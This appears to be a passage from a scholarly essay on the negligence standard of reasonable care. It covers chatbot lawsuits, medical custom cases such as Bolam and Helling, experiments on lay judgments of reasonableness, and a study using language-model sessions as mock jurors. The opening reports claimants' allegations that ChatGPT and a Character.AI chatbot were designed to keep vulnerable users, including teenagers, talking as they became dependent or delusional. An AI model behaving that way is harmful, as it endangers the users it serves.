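The best-known early case is Garcia v. Character Technologies, in which a mother alleged that her son became dependent on a role-playing chatbot from Character.AI and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal court let the main claims, including negligence, go ahead before any of the allegations had been proved, and Hurwitz and Lu cite reports of a settlement in January 2026. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced more than 20 suits by June 2026, when Florida became the first state to sue it. In October Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the claimants, announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, and expected them to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. The claimants say that OpenAI's safeguards were insufficient, especially for young users, and that it designed ChatGPT to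 keep people talking even as they became dependent or delusional. In a separate suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether either company breached its duty of care.

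In a negligence claim, the court judges how carefully the company designed, tested and monitored its chatbot. A terrible reply is evidence of carelessness but does not prove it, just as a customer's fall does not prove that the shop was badly swept. How to judge the conduct of an AI agent itself is a separate question.

The distinction does not let a company blame its chatbot. Choi is unpersuaded by the argument that an AI system is an independent actor whose unpredictable behavior breaks the link between the developer's carelessness and the injury. If the behavior was that unpredictable, the developer released a volatile system without proper controls. The developer can be liable without having foreseen the exact conversation, as long as it should have foreseen that kind of harm.

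Many of the claimants also rely on product liability, which often concerns the product more than the company's conduct. In some design-defect cases, Pennsylvania courts even exclude evidence that the manufacturer complied with industry standards. The state's supreme court explained in 2023 that such evidence diverts attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct. A jury applying that approach could find a chatbot defective even if its developer had done everything a careful company would do.

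## The medical cases and standards set by a profession

Courts have often let doctors set their own standard of care, which Hand refused to let tug owners do. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the leading English authority, the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that responsible colleagues accept, even if other doctors think the practice is wrong.

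### Two schools of thought about a relaxant

John Bolam had suffered from depression for more than a decade when he admitted himself to a London psychiatric hospital in 1954, according to *A responsible body of medical men* (2021), an article by the doctors' defense organization MDDUS. He received electroconvulsive therapy, in which an electric current sets off a seizure. The second seizure fractured his pelvis on both sides. Bolam complained that the doctor had not given him relaxant drugs, had not held him down and had not warned him of the risks, according to MDDUS's *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus*.

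Doctors disagreed about the drugs. e-lawresources' *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* summarizes evidence that giving them carried a very small risk of death and leaving them out a small risk of fractures. Mr Justice McNair told the jury that the man in the street does not set the standard for work that needs a special skill. A doctor has to show the ordinary skill of a competent doctor, not the highest skill. He meets that standard if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men" (quoted in Johnson, *Breach of duty*). He is not negligent merely because another body of opinion disagrees. The jury found for the hospital.

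Under Hand's formula, one of the two choices would usually be right. Suppose the drugs killed one patient in 20,000, and withholding them led to broken bones in one patient in 500. Fractures would then be 40 times as common as deaths, so giving the drugs would be right if a death was less than 40 times as bad as a fracture, and wrong if it was more. McNair's test did not require the jury to make that comparison. A doctor who gave the drugs and a doctor who withheld them could both be careful, which is about as clear an example of Zipursky's range of acceptable options as the law offers.

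It's less clear that the test allows a doctor to choose the second-best treatment. Responsible doctors may disagree because nobody yet knows which treatment is better, and each may be trying to do the best for the patient. The rule about skill is better evidence of a good-enough standard, since a patient with a competent surgeon has no claim merely because a more gifted one worked in the same hospital.

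### Opinions that withstand logical analysis

Taken literally, McNair's test would protect any doctor who could find a few respectable experts to agree with him. The House of Lords limited the test in 1997, in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*. Patrick Bolitho was two years old when he went into a London hospital with croup in January 1984. His breathing failed, his heart stopped and he suffered catastrophic brain damage. The hospital admitted that a doctor should have come when the nurses called. But the doctor said that she would not have put a tube into his windpipe even if she had come, so the claim depended on whether that decision would have been negligent.

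An expert for the hospital, Dr Dinwiddie, thought that Patrick's symptoms had suggested too small a risk of total respiratory failure to justify such an invasive procedure. According to Timms' *Bolitho Test*, the trial judge, as a layman, found the opposing argument appealing but would not substitute his own view for the experts'. The House of Lords agreed with him. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court must be satisfied that a body of medical opinion has a logical basis, and he found that this one had. He added that a judge will very seldom be right to reject the genuine view of a competent expert.

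Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, connects this limit to the usual balancing of risks and burdens. Lord Browne-Wilkinson wrote that a reasonable view presupposes that the experts have weighed the relative risks and benefits. The court therefore leaves the weighing to the profession, but checks that the experts did this and that their conclusion follows. A doctor can still lose under this test. Berz cites Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority (1999), in which the court found it indefensible not to refer a patient for investigation, even though serious harm was unlikely.

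In practice, official guidelines now settle much of what counts as reasonable care. A doctor who follows guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England, has strong evidence of reasonable practice unless the guidance is demonstrably flawed. A doctor who departs from an established protocol should be able to explain why.

### What patients would want to know

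Courts would now apply a different test to Bolam's complaint that nobody had warned him. In Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a diabetic woman whose obstetrician had not told her that her baby's shoulders might get stuck during birth. It held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant, or if the doctor should realize that this particular patient would.

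The reasonable person in this test is the patient. Doctors know more than patients about how often an operation damages the voice, but they have no special knowledge of how much that matters to a singer. The court therefore had good reason not to let the profession decide which risks must be disclosed. The test sets no minimum probability, so an unlikely risk can be material if it is severe enough. Berz gives the example of a 1 to 2 percent risk of paralysis from surgery.

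The judges were less willing to stop doctors from deciding which alternative treatments to mention. In the UK Supreme Court case *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist saw Neil McCulloch, 39, who had come into hospital with chest pains. She did not mention anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he told her he was no longer in pain and there was no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He went home and died the next day after a cardiac arrest. Some doctors would have prescribed the drugs, but a responsible body of opinion supported her approach.

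His family argued that a court should decide which alternatives were reasonable. The Supreme Court unanimously held that McNair's test applies to that question. In the court's example, a doctor thinks only four of ten possible treatments are reasonable, and a responsible body of opinion supports ruling out the other six. The doctor must discuss all four with the patient, along with doing nothing if that is reasonable, but need not mention the other six.

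The profession therefore controls which options reach the patient, and the patient chooses among them. This weakens Montgomery more than it may seem to, because a second doctor might reasonably keep six of the ten and give the same patient a wider choice. The court worried about bombarding patients with information, creating uncertainty for doctors, and making doctors present treatments they consider inappropriate. The last worry is serious, but a cardiologist could tell a patient that some colleagues would prescribe ibuprofen, and explain why she wouldn't, without offering to prescribe it herself.

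### One patient in 25,000

In *Bolam*, *Bolitho* and *McCulloch*, the defendants won with the support of one part of a divided profession. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held ophthalmologists liable even though they had followed the standard practice of their whole specialty.

Barbara Helling first saw Dr. Carey and his partner in 1959 because she was nearsighted. She came back ten times between 1963 and 1968, and the doctors blamed her problems on her contact lenses. On the last visit, Carey tested her eye pressure for the first time and found glaucoma. In this disease, rising pressure damages the optic nerve, usually with few symptoms until much of the damage is irreversible. Helling was 32 and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or longer.

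Experts for both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 unless something suggested glaucoma. Carey testified that the disease affects 2 to 3 percent of people over 40, but no more than about one in 25,000 younger people. The jury found for the doctors, but the Supreme Court reversed, with all nine judges agreeing on the result. The majority called the test simple, harmless and "relatively inexpensive", though it gave no price. It said that the one patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as people over 40. Quoting Hand's opinion on the tugs, it held that the doctors had been negligent as a matter of law, so a new jury would decide only how much they owed.

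The argument about equal protection depends on hindsight. Nobody could know beforehand which patient was the one in 25,000, so protecting her meant testing all of them. Under Hand's formula, the test is worth giving if it costs less than the loss divided by 25,000. If losing most of one's sight is valued at $1 million, the test is worth up to $40, and at $100,000 it is worth up to $4. The court did not do this calculation, though it may well have reached the right answer, especially for a patient who was already being examined.

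The first test also imposes burdens beyond its price. The majority said that no judgment was involved, but Justice Utter acknowledged in a separate opinion that a high reading requires further tests to confirm or rule out glaucoma. If 2 percent of healthy young patients had a high reading, there would be about 500 false alarms for every real case, each causing expense and worry. False positives are a standard criticism of the decision. The medical review *New perspectives on glaucoma screening* (1981) lists conditions that a screening program should meet, including that treatment works better before symptoms appear than after, and that the disease is common enough to justify the cost. The second of these is harder to meet for glaucoma in people under 40.

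Utter also found it illogical for judges without medical training to say that doctors who had taken every usual precaution had failed to take reasonable care. He thought the court was choosing which of two blameless parties should bear the loss, and he would have openly called this something close to strict liability, which would have spared the doctors the stigma of negligence. But his version of strict liability applied only where a test was simple, harmless and definitive and early treatment worked. Judges would therefore still have had to evaluate the precaution, which is most of what they do in a negligence case.

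The majority called the case "unique", but its principle remained law in Washington. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the same court held that reasonable prudence could still require more than the profession's own standard, despite a new statute on medical negligence. The patient was 54 and had severe myopia, which doubled her risk of glaucoma. LexPlug's *Harris v. Groth* summarizes a 1983 decision on another statute, which required the care of a "reasonably prudent" provider. Utter, now writing for the majority, concluded that the legislature had adopted Helling's principle by choosing those words over the older "average practitioner".

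### What other doctors regard as competent

For most of the twentieth century, American legal scholars thought that medical custom determined what doctors owed their patients. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, writes that doctors were subject to the ordinary rule around 1900 and attributes their later privilege to the profession's rising social status. Courts defended this privilege by arguing that jurors could not judge medicine and that doctors could be trusted to put patients first.

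Peters thinks doctors' habits do not deserve so much trust. Doctors who own a laboratory order far more tests than doctors who don't. Fifteen years after a major study showed that rigorous control of blood glucose reduces the complications of diabetes, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of annual tests. Yet in 2017 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld a decision that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

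Many courts had already moved away from custom. By 2000, about 40 percent of states described the standard in terms of reasonable care. Other states officially followed custom but let experts testify that treatment was unacceptable without showing what most doctors did, which the experts often could not know.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved its first Restatement of medical malpractice law on May 21, 2024, according to Practical Neurology's *Updated Medical Malpractice Legal Standards Detailed in New Report* (2025). Section 5 requires "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. Customary practice is evidence of competent care, but a jury may find that it falls short. Each state can decide whether to adopt the new standard.

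Early drafts came close to creating a presumption that customary care was good enough. Peters, who advised the drafters, expected defense lawyers to complain that the draft abandoned custom. Instead, the patients' side objected that it still gave custom too much weight. The drafters dropped the presumption in January 2024 but kept a comment that prevailing practices are usually competent.

Section 5 shifts the standard from what doctors do to what doctors think acceptable. The change matters most when the two differ, as when busy doctors skip a test they all believe they should do, and much less when the doctors' beliefs are themselves at fault. Helling would probably lose under Section 5, because the experts agreed that competent ophthalmologists did not routinely test people her age. Peters suspects that the drafters avoided the phrase "reasonable physician" so that jurors would not invent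 medical norms of their own. The result is surprisingly close to McNair's test, since both depend on the opinion of the defendant's peers and can allow for more than one school of thought.

epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025), a digest of a medical journal article on the Restatement, notes that doctors below the median may still be competent. This is a clearer case of good-enough conduct than the relaxant in *Bolam*, where the best treatment was in dispute, because everyone can agree that some doctors are better than others.

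Giving jurors more power over custom may not change many verdicts. In the studies Peters reviews, patients won only about half of the trials that independent physicians thought they should win, and 10 to 20 percent of those the physicians rated as weak. Peters concludes that jurors give doctors the benefit of the doubt. Better lawyers and experts on the doctors' side could also explain part of the pattern.

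### Using AI badly, and not using it

A profession's standard also has to cover when its members should adopt a new tool. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, addressed this for AI in a legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. It is not binding, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier work on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The statement's main conclusion about professionals is that AI is a tool like any other, so they must use reasonable care and skill in deciding whether and how to use it.

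Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* reports several ways professionals can fall short when using AI. They might fail to investigate a system from an untested provider before using it for clients, or fail to make sure someone has tested it for the task. They must be able to explain to clients, at least in broad terms, how the system works. A solicitor who puts confidential information into an insecure system is very likely in breach, as is anyone who does not oversee the system's output.

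A professional can also be negligent by not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives the taskforce's three examples: a radiologist who does not use an AI system that is extremely effective at identifying tumors and available at a reasonable cost; an auditor who does not use one that could check more transactions for fraud than people could practically review; and a solicitor with a huge number of documents to review who never tells the client that AI tools might help.

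The radiologist resembles the tug owner without a working radio, but the taskforce did not adopt Hand's approach to the tugs. It wrote that the answer will depend on any guidance from professional bodies and on expert evidence about what competent professionals do. As long as few radiologists use such a system, one who doesn't can point to many responsible colleagues who don't either. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the medical implications, notes that she might still be open to criticism if her refusal did not withstand logical analysis. A judge would then have to use a power that Lord Browne-Wilkinson expected to be used very seldom. Once most radiologists have adopted the system, those who have not will probably be negligent under the ordinary test.

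Berz argues that better average performance does not by itself oblige a doctor to use AI. She accepts that some systems outperform doctors at particular tasks, citing a Google system that had beaten human experts at reading mammograms by 2020. But she would impose a duty only where an institution has endorsed the system and the doctor has enough information about it to make an informed judgment. Froomkin and colleagues, whom she quotes, predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would require the use of demonstrably superior machines in some areas of diagnosis.

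Berz is right that an average can mislead, because a system that does better overall may do worse for a minority group that includes the patient. Her worry about opaque systems is less persuasive, since doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands because trials show that they work. Waiting for institutions to endorse a system also protects individual doctors, but if hospitals are slow to adopt it, Hand's problem could recur at the hospital level.

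The duty to oversee AI is awkward when the system is more accurate than the person overseeing it. A radiologist may harm the patient by overruling a correct result or by accepting a wrong one. Clyde & Co advise clinicians to record why they used a tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. A clinician who reasonably relied on a wrong answer has probably not breached the duty of care, and the patient may have to claim against the developer instead. Britain's strict liability for defective products may cover a scanner with built-in AI, but probably not a chatbot that a doctor consults. A patient whose doctor carelessly failed to use AI faces the difficulty of proving what the system would have found.

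## Experiments on how people judge reasonable care

A radiologist can find out what other radiologists regard as competent, but a farmer or a trucking company usually has no profession to follow. If someone sues them in an American court, the jurors must rely mostly on their own sense of what is reasonable. Economists and Kantians have both claimed that this ordinary sense agrees with their theory. Several researchers have tested these claims on people recruited online.

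### Between the average and the ideal

Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, asked 217 people about 13 quantities that could matter in a legal dispute, such as how many weeks a person waits for a criminal trial. One group estimated the average quantity, a second the ideal quantity and a third the reasonable quantity. A fourth group estimated the "legally reasonable" quantity after reading how jurors compare a person's conduct with reasonable conduct. Each participant gave only one kind of estimate, so nobody could deliberately place the reasonable figure between the average and the ideal.

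| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Reasonable | Legally reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17.1 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| Loud events a year at a football field near a quiet neighborhood | 29.9 | 10.5 | 16.1 | 13.2 |
| Lawyer's hourly fee for work for a charity | $134 | $51 | $65 | $76 |
| Interest rate on a loan | 9.2% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 12.8% | 22.2% | 31.6% | 18.5% |

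For 11 of the 13 quantities, the mean reasonable figure fell between the average and the ideal, and so did 11 of the legally reasonable figures. Safety spending is an odd exception, because people are very unlikely to think a reasonable carmaker spends more than an ideal one. Each group had only about 54 members, so a few very high answers could have caused this result.

Tobia also ran two smaller experiments on 20 everyday quantities, using averages and ideals from an earlier study of the word "normal" by Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe. By Tobia's count, the reasonable figure fell between the average and the ideal for 17 quantities when 48 people judged what was reasonable, and for 18 when 59 others judged what was legally reasonable. Among the exceptions, people thought it reasonable to read 8.7 books a year, less than the supposed average of 10.1 and far below the ideal of 26.2. The reasonable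 amounts of exercise and housecleaning were also below average. When participants imagined themselves on a jury, however, the figures for books and exercise rose to between the average and the ideal. People may therefore not show the same leniency toward precautions in court, even though taking care is often an effort too.

To see how much the average and the ideal each contribute, Tobia converted the answers to logarithms and fitted a model to them. For the 13 legal quantities, the weights act roughly as exponents:

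legally reasonable ≈ average^0.364 × ideal^0.650

For the lawyer's fee, this gives about $77, and the participants' mean was $76. The ideal has more influence than the average, though both clearly matter. The result is less clear for the group that judged the same quantities without any mention of law. In that group, the weight on the average was only 0.177, which was not significant by Tobia's strict threshold, and a model using the ideal alone did nearly as well.

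One rival explanation is that people disagree about the ideal and settle on the middle of the competing ideals. Tobia replies that the reasonable figures would then fall on both sides of the mean ideal, but they nearly always fall on the side toward the average. It is harder to rule out that some participants took "reasonable" to mean average and others took it to mean ideal. If they split evenly, the mean for trial delays would be 12 weeks, close to the 11 that Tobia found, even though no individual had blended the two senses. Jurors who split this way would have to argue about what the word means, while jurors who all blend the two senses might agree fairly quickly.

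Even if individuals blend the ideal with common practice, they might do so by relaxing the ideal, by tightening common practice, or by treating both as evidence of what is reasonable. Tobia does not choose among these, but suggests that Zipursky's moderate person probably fits the first.

### Other countries, and Reddit

Nearly all of this research has been done on English-speaking Americans. To test whether the pattern holds elsewhere, Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues surveyed 2,351 people in ten countries, including Brazil, India, Lithuania and the United States, for *The Nature of Reasonableness* (2025). They found what they call a subtle commonality across languages, legal systems and levels of legal expertise, which they connect with the hybrid account. They take this as evidence against the common view that "reasonable" is just a vague word that lawyers find convenient.

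People in different countries can share a concept of reasonable care and still set different standards. If they all combine the average with the ideal, they will demand more care where drivers are usually more careful.

Baumgartner and Kneer (2023), in *The meaning of 'reasonable'*, challenge the hybrid account with evidence from ordinary writing. They trained a computer model to sort adjectives into three classes, using people's tendency to join adjectives of similar tone with "and", as in "cruel and manipulative". Evaluative words, such as "honest", express praise or criticism as part of their meaning. Value-associated words, such as "sunny", have pleasant or unpleasant associations, which can disappear in some contexts. Descriptive words, such as "wooden", have neither feature. The model correctly sorted about 91 percent of the words that the researchers had already classified.

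Baumgartner and Kneer applied a classifier to about 37,000 Reddit comments, and it classed "reasonable" as evaluative in 53 percent of uses, value-associated in 30 percent and descriptive in 17 percent. They argue that a hybrid word should be mostly value-associated, so they conclude that the results favor accounts on which "reasonable" refers to what is good.

This depends heavily on their definition of a hybrid, as they partly acknowledge. Someone who calls a landlord "reasonable and fair" is praising him, but the praise may be for conduct somewhere between that of the usual landlord and the perfect one. The classification also has some strange results. "Unreasonable" was classed as evaluative in only 19 percent of uses, although they had expected it to behave like "reasonable", and "prudent" was classed as mainly descriptive. Tobia's numbers are more direct evidence of where people put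 the threshold.

The Reddit study does raise a problem for jury instructions. Judges often explain reasonable care as "ordinary care", but the model classed "ordinary" as descriptive in 84 percent of uses. A juror who hears this explanation may therefore think more about what people usually do than if the judge had only said "reasonable". Baumgartner and Kneer also cite Nyarko and Sanga's comparison of how judges and laypeople use "reasonable". Judges used it as a hybrid, while laypeople's use was closer to "sensible" and "valid".

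### What everyone else would have done

In *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, Jaeger (2021) tested judgments closer to those in a lawsuit by asking 99 people to act as jurors in four short negligence cases. In one, a man was burned in an accident that a trucking company could have prevented by buying chemical trucks with reinforced sides. The safer trucks would have saved society an expected $50,000, and they cost either $25,000 or $75,000 more than the trucks the company bought. Participants also learned that either 90 percent or 10 percent of those in the company's position would have bought the safer trucks. Each participant saw every combination of cost and percentage once, along with a standard jury instruction from Delaware.

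Participants found the defendant negligent 77 percent of the time when 90 percent of others would have taken the precaution, and 49 percent of the time when only 10 percent would have. Whether the precaution was worth its cost made no significant difference. Jaeger then repeated the experiment with 111 people, widening the gap between costs and benefits so that one was nine times the other, and got the same result. Across both experiments, participants found negligence in 66.5 percent of cases where the precaution was worth its cost and 63.3 percent of cases where it was not.

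Finding no effect is weaker evidence than finding a clear one, and Jaeger does not conclude that jurors never consider cost. But the participants could probably follow the figures. Jaeger had given the same materials to a small class of joint-degree students in law and economics, and nearly all of them applied the economic test. These students had presumably learned to read "reasonable" that way.

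Participants did not treat custom as decisive either. In the first experiment, 42 percent condemned a company that had done what nine in ten others would do and had skipped only a precaution that wasn't worth its cost. Many people would apparently agree with Hand's refusal to let the towing trade set its own standard.

Two further experiments, with 60 and 53 people, varied the share of others who would have avoided the injury from 0 to 90 percent. Findings of negligence rose fairly steadily with that share. They should have jumped at around 50 percent if people thought reasonable conduct was whatever most people do, and much earlier if people expected everyone to match the most careful. Jaeger notes that the steady rise could be because each person thinks in degrees or because different people have different cutoffs, an ambiguity much like the one in Tobia's means.

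### Cost, probability and severity

In 2025 Jaeger left out custom and looked more closely at the parts of Hand's formula. Across five experiments, 1,046 people each read one case and rated from 1 to 8 how far they agreed that the defendant was negligent. In the first experiment, a farmer chose a cheaper farming method that risked a landslide onto a neighbor's barn. Depending on the version, the safe method would have cost $6 or $100,000 more, the chance of a landslide was 0.2 percent or 20 percent, and the barn was worth $4,000 or $400,000.

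With these figures, the $6 precaution was always worth taking and the $100,000 precaution never was, so someone who followed the formula would judge by the price alone. The average rating did depend on cost, at 5.9 when safety was cheap and 4.3 when it was expensive. But it also depended on the likelihood of a landslide, at 5.6 when one was likely and 4.7 when it was unlikely. The value of the barn made practically no difference. Even when the barn was worth only $4,000, 44 percent thought Dylan negligent for not spending $100,000 to remove a 20 percent chance of losing it.

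| Case | Participants | Effect of cost | Effect of probability | Effect of severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer and landslide | 214 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Man with a private cricket field | 199 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company with the same cricket field | 209 | No | Yes | No |
| Farmer, new figures | 215 | Yes | Yes | Not tested separately |
| Farmer, new figures, with the cost-benefit result stated | 209 | Yes | Yes | Not tested separately |

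Perhaps people wanted to balance costs and benefits but did not make the effort to do the arithmetic. In the last experiment, participants were therefore told which farming method a cost-benefit analysis recommended. The probability of a landslide still affected their ratings. The average rating was 4.1 when safety was expensive and a landslide unlikely, and at least 5.8 in the other three combinations. Jaeger points out that this looks rather like Lord Reid's position after the harbor fire, that expense excuses people from removing a small risk but not a substantial one.

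Jaeger takes the extra influence of probability as evidence for the Kantian view that it is wrong to impose significant risks. That influence fits the narrow version of the view, in which probability matters most. But hardly anyone who noticed they were ignoring the difference between a $4,000 barn and a $400,000 one would defend doing so. The participants evidently did not notice, since in the first experiment they reported that cost, probability and severity had influenced them about equally.

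Jaeger also considers a less flattering explanation from psychology. Most people would rather face a 45 percent chance of losing $6,000 than a 90 percent chance of losing $3,000, although the expected loss is the same. If people generally focus more on how likely a loss is than on how big it is, jurors could do the same without any view about equal freedom.

The effect of cost is also hard to interpret. In one version of the cricket case, a safety net would have cost the owner $4. A participant might think that anyone should spend $4 on safety, without comparing it to the expected injuries. Jaeger therefore treats the measured effect of cost as an upper limit on the effect of cost-benefit reasoning. The experiments also don't show that probability matters more than cost. Probability had a larger effect than cost in the fourth experiment and a smaller one in the fifth, and neither difference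 was statistically significant.

### Why cost mattered only in the later paper

Jaeger mainly suggests that in 2021 information about custom crowded out information about cost. Jurors who hear that nine in ten people would have bought the safer truck may feel they know enough. A 2022 study by Choshen-Hillel, Guttel and Harel supports this. In one of their cases, a farmer sprayed his trees to gain or save $5,000 worth of fruit, although the spray could harm trees on neighboring farms. The researchers said nothing about custom, and participants were more likely to find the farmer unreasonable when the expected harm exceeded the benefit.

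The expensive precautions also differed between the studies. In 2021 they cost at most nine times what they would save, while in 2025 some participants read about a $14,400 net that would prevent an expected loss of $6, and such an extreme figure is easier to notice. Tobia and colleagues suggest that the wording of the 2021 jury instruction may also have affected people's judgments, but Jaeger doubts it because jurors usually pay little attention to such wording.

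The type of defendant may also matter. All the defendants in the two 2021 experiments on cost were companies. Of the 2025 experiments, only the one with a company as defendant found no significant effect of cost, even though its facts were otherwise the same as in the case of the man with the cricket field. Jaeger cites earlier research showing that people hold companies to a higher standard than individuals. They may accept "it was too expensive" from a neighbor but not from a corporation. An experiment that independently varied the type of defendant and the information about custom could separate the two explanations. Until then, it seems safest to say that ordinary people give cost some weight when judging individuals, but that other considerations can easily displace it.

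### Judging after the accident

Participants may have been so strict partly because somebody had already suffered harm in every one of these lawsuits. When the man with the cricket field skipped a $14,400 net that would have prevented a 1 percent chance of a $600 injury, 69 percent still found him negligent. Jaeger suspects that some participants were in effect applying strict liability, because they thought whoever causes an injury should pay for it.

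According to Baumgartner and Kneer, Kneer's 2022 work found that people's judgments of whether a decision was reasonable also depend strongly on whether the outcome was good or bad, and that this is probably not a bias.

An accident can be useful evidence when nobody knows how dangerous the conduct was. If a shelf collapses in its first week, it was probably weaker than it looked. But if everyone already knows that the risk was 1 percent, the collapse is no further evidence of the danger. If people still judge the conduct more harshly after an accident, either they are making a mistake or their idea of reasonableness depends partly on luck. Negligence law officially allows neither, but jurors cannot easily disregard their knowledge that the accident happened.

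A written case of about 350 words differs from a trial in both format and content. The format may not matter much, since Jaeger cites a review which found that more realistic presentations, such as videotapes, did not systematically change mock jurors' conclusions. The content is a greater concern, because real jurors hear rival experts, deliberate together and almost never receive exact figures for burden, probability and loss.

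Jurors rarely receive exact figures for custom either, so they have to guess how many people would have taken a precaution. People often overestimate what others can see, know and resist. Jaeger warns that such errors could turn the reasonable person into something like a reasonable superhero. A driver who failed to notice a cyclist might lose the case because the jurors wrongly believed that nearly everyone would have noticed.

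### A threshold that moves with conduct

If the hybrid account is right, the standard of care depends partly on how people behave, or at least on how jurors think they behave. In Tobia's model, doubling the average while the ideal stays the same would raise the legally reasonable amount by about 29 percent. But the model compares different quantities at one time, so it does not show what would happen if one of them changed. Jaeger's 2021 experiments tested this more directly by varying the facts about conduct. Across all four experiments, raising the share of people who would have avoided the injury from 10 to 90 percent raised findings of negligence from about 50 to 77 percent.

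Members of a trade that becomes careless can therefore expect some leniency from jurors, even though the law does not treat custom as conclusive. The ideal limits this leniency, and so does the fact that about half of Jaeger's participants were ready to condemn what 90 percent of people would have done.

The standard can also become stricter. Suppose that courts with an average delay of 17 weeks all cut it to the 10 weeks that Tobia's model treats as legally reasonable. If the ideal remained at about 7 weeks, the model would then give about 8 weeks as the reasonable figure, and once every court had met that, 7.5. A standard that permits less than the ideal would therefore approach the ideal if everyone kept complying. In practice some people always fall short, and the ideal may change too. Still, this kind of good-enough standard is less settled than a fixed threshold, and careful people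 can make it more demanding for everyone else.

The hybrid standard also differs from the economists' optimum, which changes when costs or risks change. If more companies buy reinforced trucks, the hybrid standard rises even if the trucks are no cheaper or more effective. An economist would call the change an error unless the purchases revealed something new about the trucks, while Baker and Parameswaran might say that people are coordinating on a new common level of care.

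### Do jurors' judgments have authority?

None of this shows that courts ought to use a hybrid standard, because how people judge is not in itself a reason to think they judge well. Jaeger accepts this but offers several arguments for giving lay judgment some authority, including that a legal word should keep its ordinary meaning and that the law should reflect what the public considers just. The argument from the role of the jury is stronger, because American law deliberately leaves reasonableness to members of the community. If a judge dismisses a claim because the precaution was not worth its cost, and jurors would not have cared about that, the judge has taken the decision away from them and applied a different test.

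The legal theorist Jiménez objects more generally to drawing conclusions about legal concepts from laypeople's judgments, because he thinks such concepts belong to the lawyers who know how to use them. Baumgartner and Kneer reply that this cannot be true of a word that judges give to jurors with almost no explanation. Their reply seems right for American negligence cases, but it is weaker in England, where a judge sitting alone usually decides such cases.

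But the jury's authority to decide a case does not make every habit behind its decisions part of the standard. People apparently treat a decision as less reasonable because it turned out badly, and they ignored the value of the barn without realizing it. If ordinary judgment defined reasonable care, a court would have no grounds for telling jurors to disregard the outcome. Jaeger advocates only a partly empirical standard, in which common conduct is evidence that other considerations can outweigh. Defending that standard while rejecting the influence of luck requires an argument about fairness, which a survey cannot supply, for treating common conduct and outcomes differently. One such argument is that people can often find out beforehand what others do, but not how things will turn out.

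## Experiments on how language models judge reasonableness

Surveying ordinary people takes time and money, so most judges and companies never do it and rely on their own sense of what others consider reasonable. They could instead ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learns from large amounts of human writing. The model's answers are more useful the more closely they match people's judgments of which conduct is reasonable. This match also matters for AI systems that have to act carefully themselves, though a system can judge correctly what is reasonable and still act unreasonably.

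### Sessions as experimental subjects

Asking a model directly whether somebody was negligent would show little, because it has been trained on casebooks and law reviews and may repeat legal doctrine instead of reflecting lay judgment. Models also tend to give the answer a user seems to want. If a model sees two versions of a case side by side, one with a cheap precaution and one with an expensive one, it can easily infer that its answers should differ.

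Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, treats each session with a language model as a separate experimental subject. A model accessed through a programming interface starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so it cannot adjust its answer in one session to fit its answer in another. Arbel randomly assigns sessions to different versions of a case and compares how much the ratings change between versions. A model may use a rating scale differently from people, but the same fact can still make both judge more harshly. Many sessions also start with a persona, such as Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old homeowner with a high school education who leans Democrat.

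This prevents sessions from coordinating, but a model can still guess what the experimenter has in mind within a single session. A model that reads that 90 percent of companies would have bought a safer truck can infer that the experimenter considers the figure important. Human participants can do the same, though models may be quicker to act on the hint. Jaeger's results, published in 2021, may also be in some models' training data. Arbel acknowledges being unable to rule out such problems completely.

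### Custom and cost again

Arbel repeated the first of Jaeger's 2021 experiments with seven models and 99 personas. Each persona judged four accident cases, one for each combination of common practice and cost. The models also judged the cases without personas, for a total of 5,544 planned trials. The 21-point negligence score combines the verdict with the model's confidence in it.

| Who judged | Effect of common practice (points) | Effect of cost (points) |
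|---|---|---|
| People | 4.98 | 1.1 (not significant) |
| Models with personas | 9.71 | 4.41 |
| Models without personas | 8.50 | 6.75 |

Like people, the models gave more weight to what others do than to whether a precaution was worth its cost. Their ratings were harsher when 90 percent of others would have taken the precaution than when 10 percent would have, and this difference was larger than the one between precautions that were worth their cost and those that were not. With personas, six of the seven models showed this order, all but Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arbel finds this notable because legal textbooks emphasize costs and benefits and treat custom only as evidence, so a model that merely repeated doctrine would presumably have put cost first.

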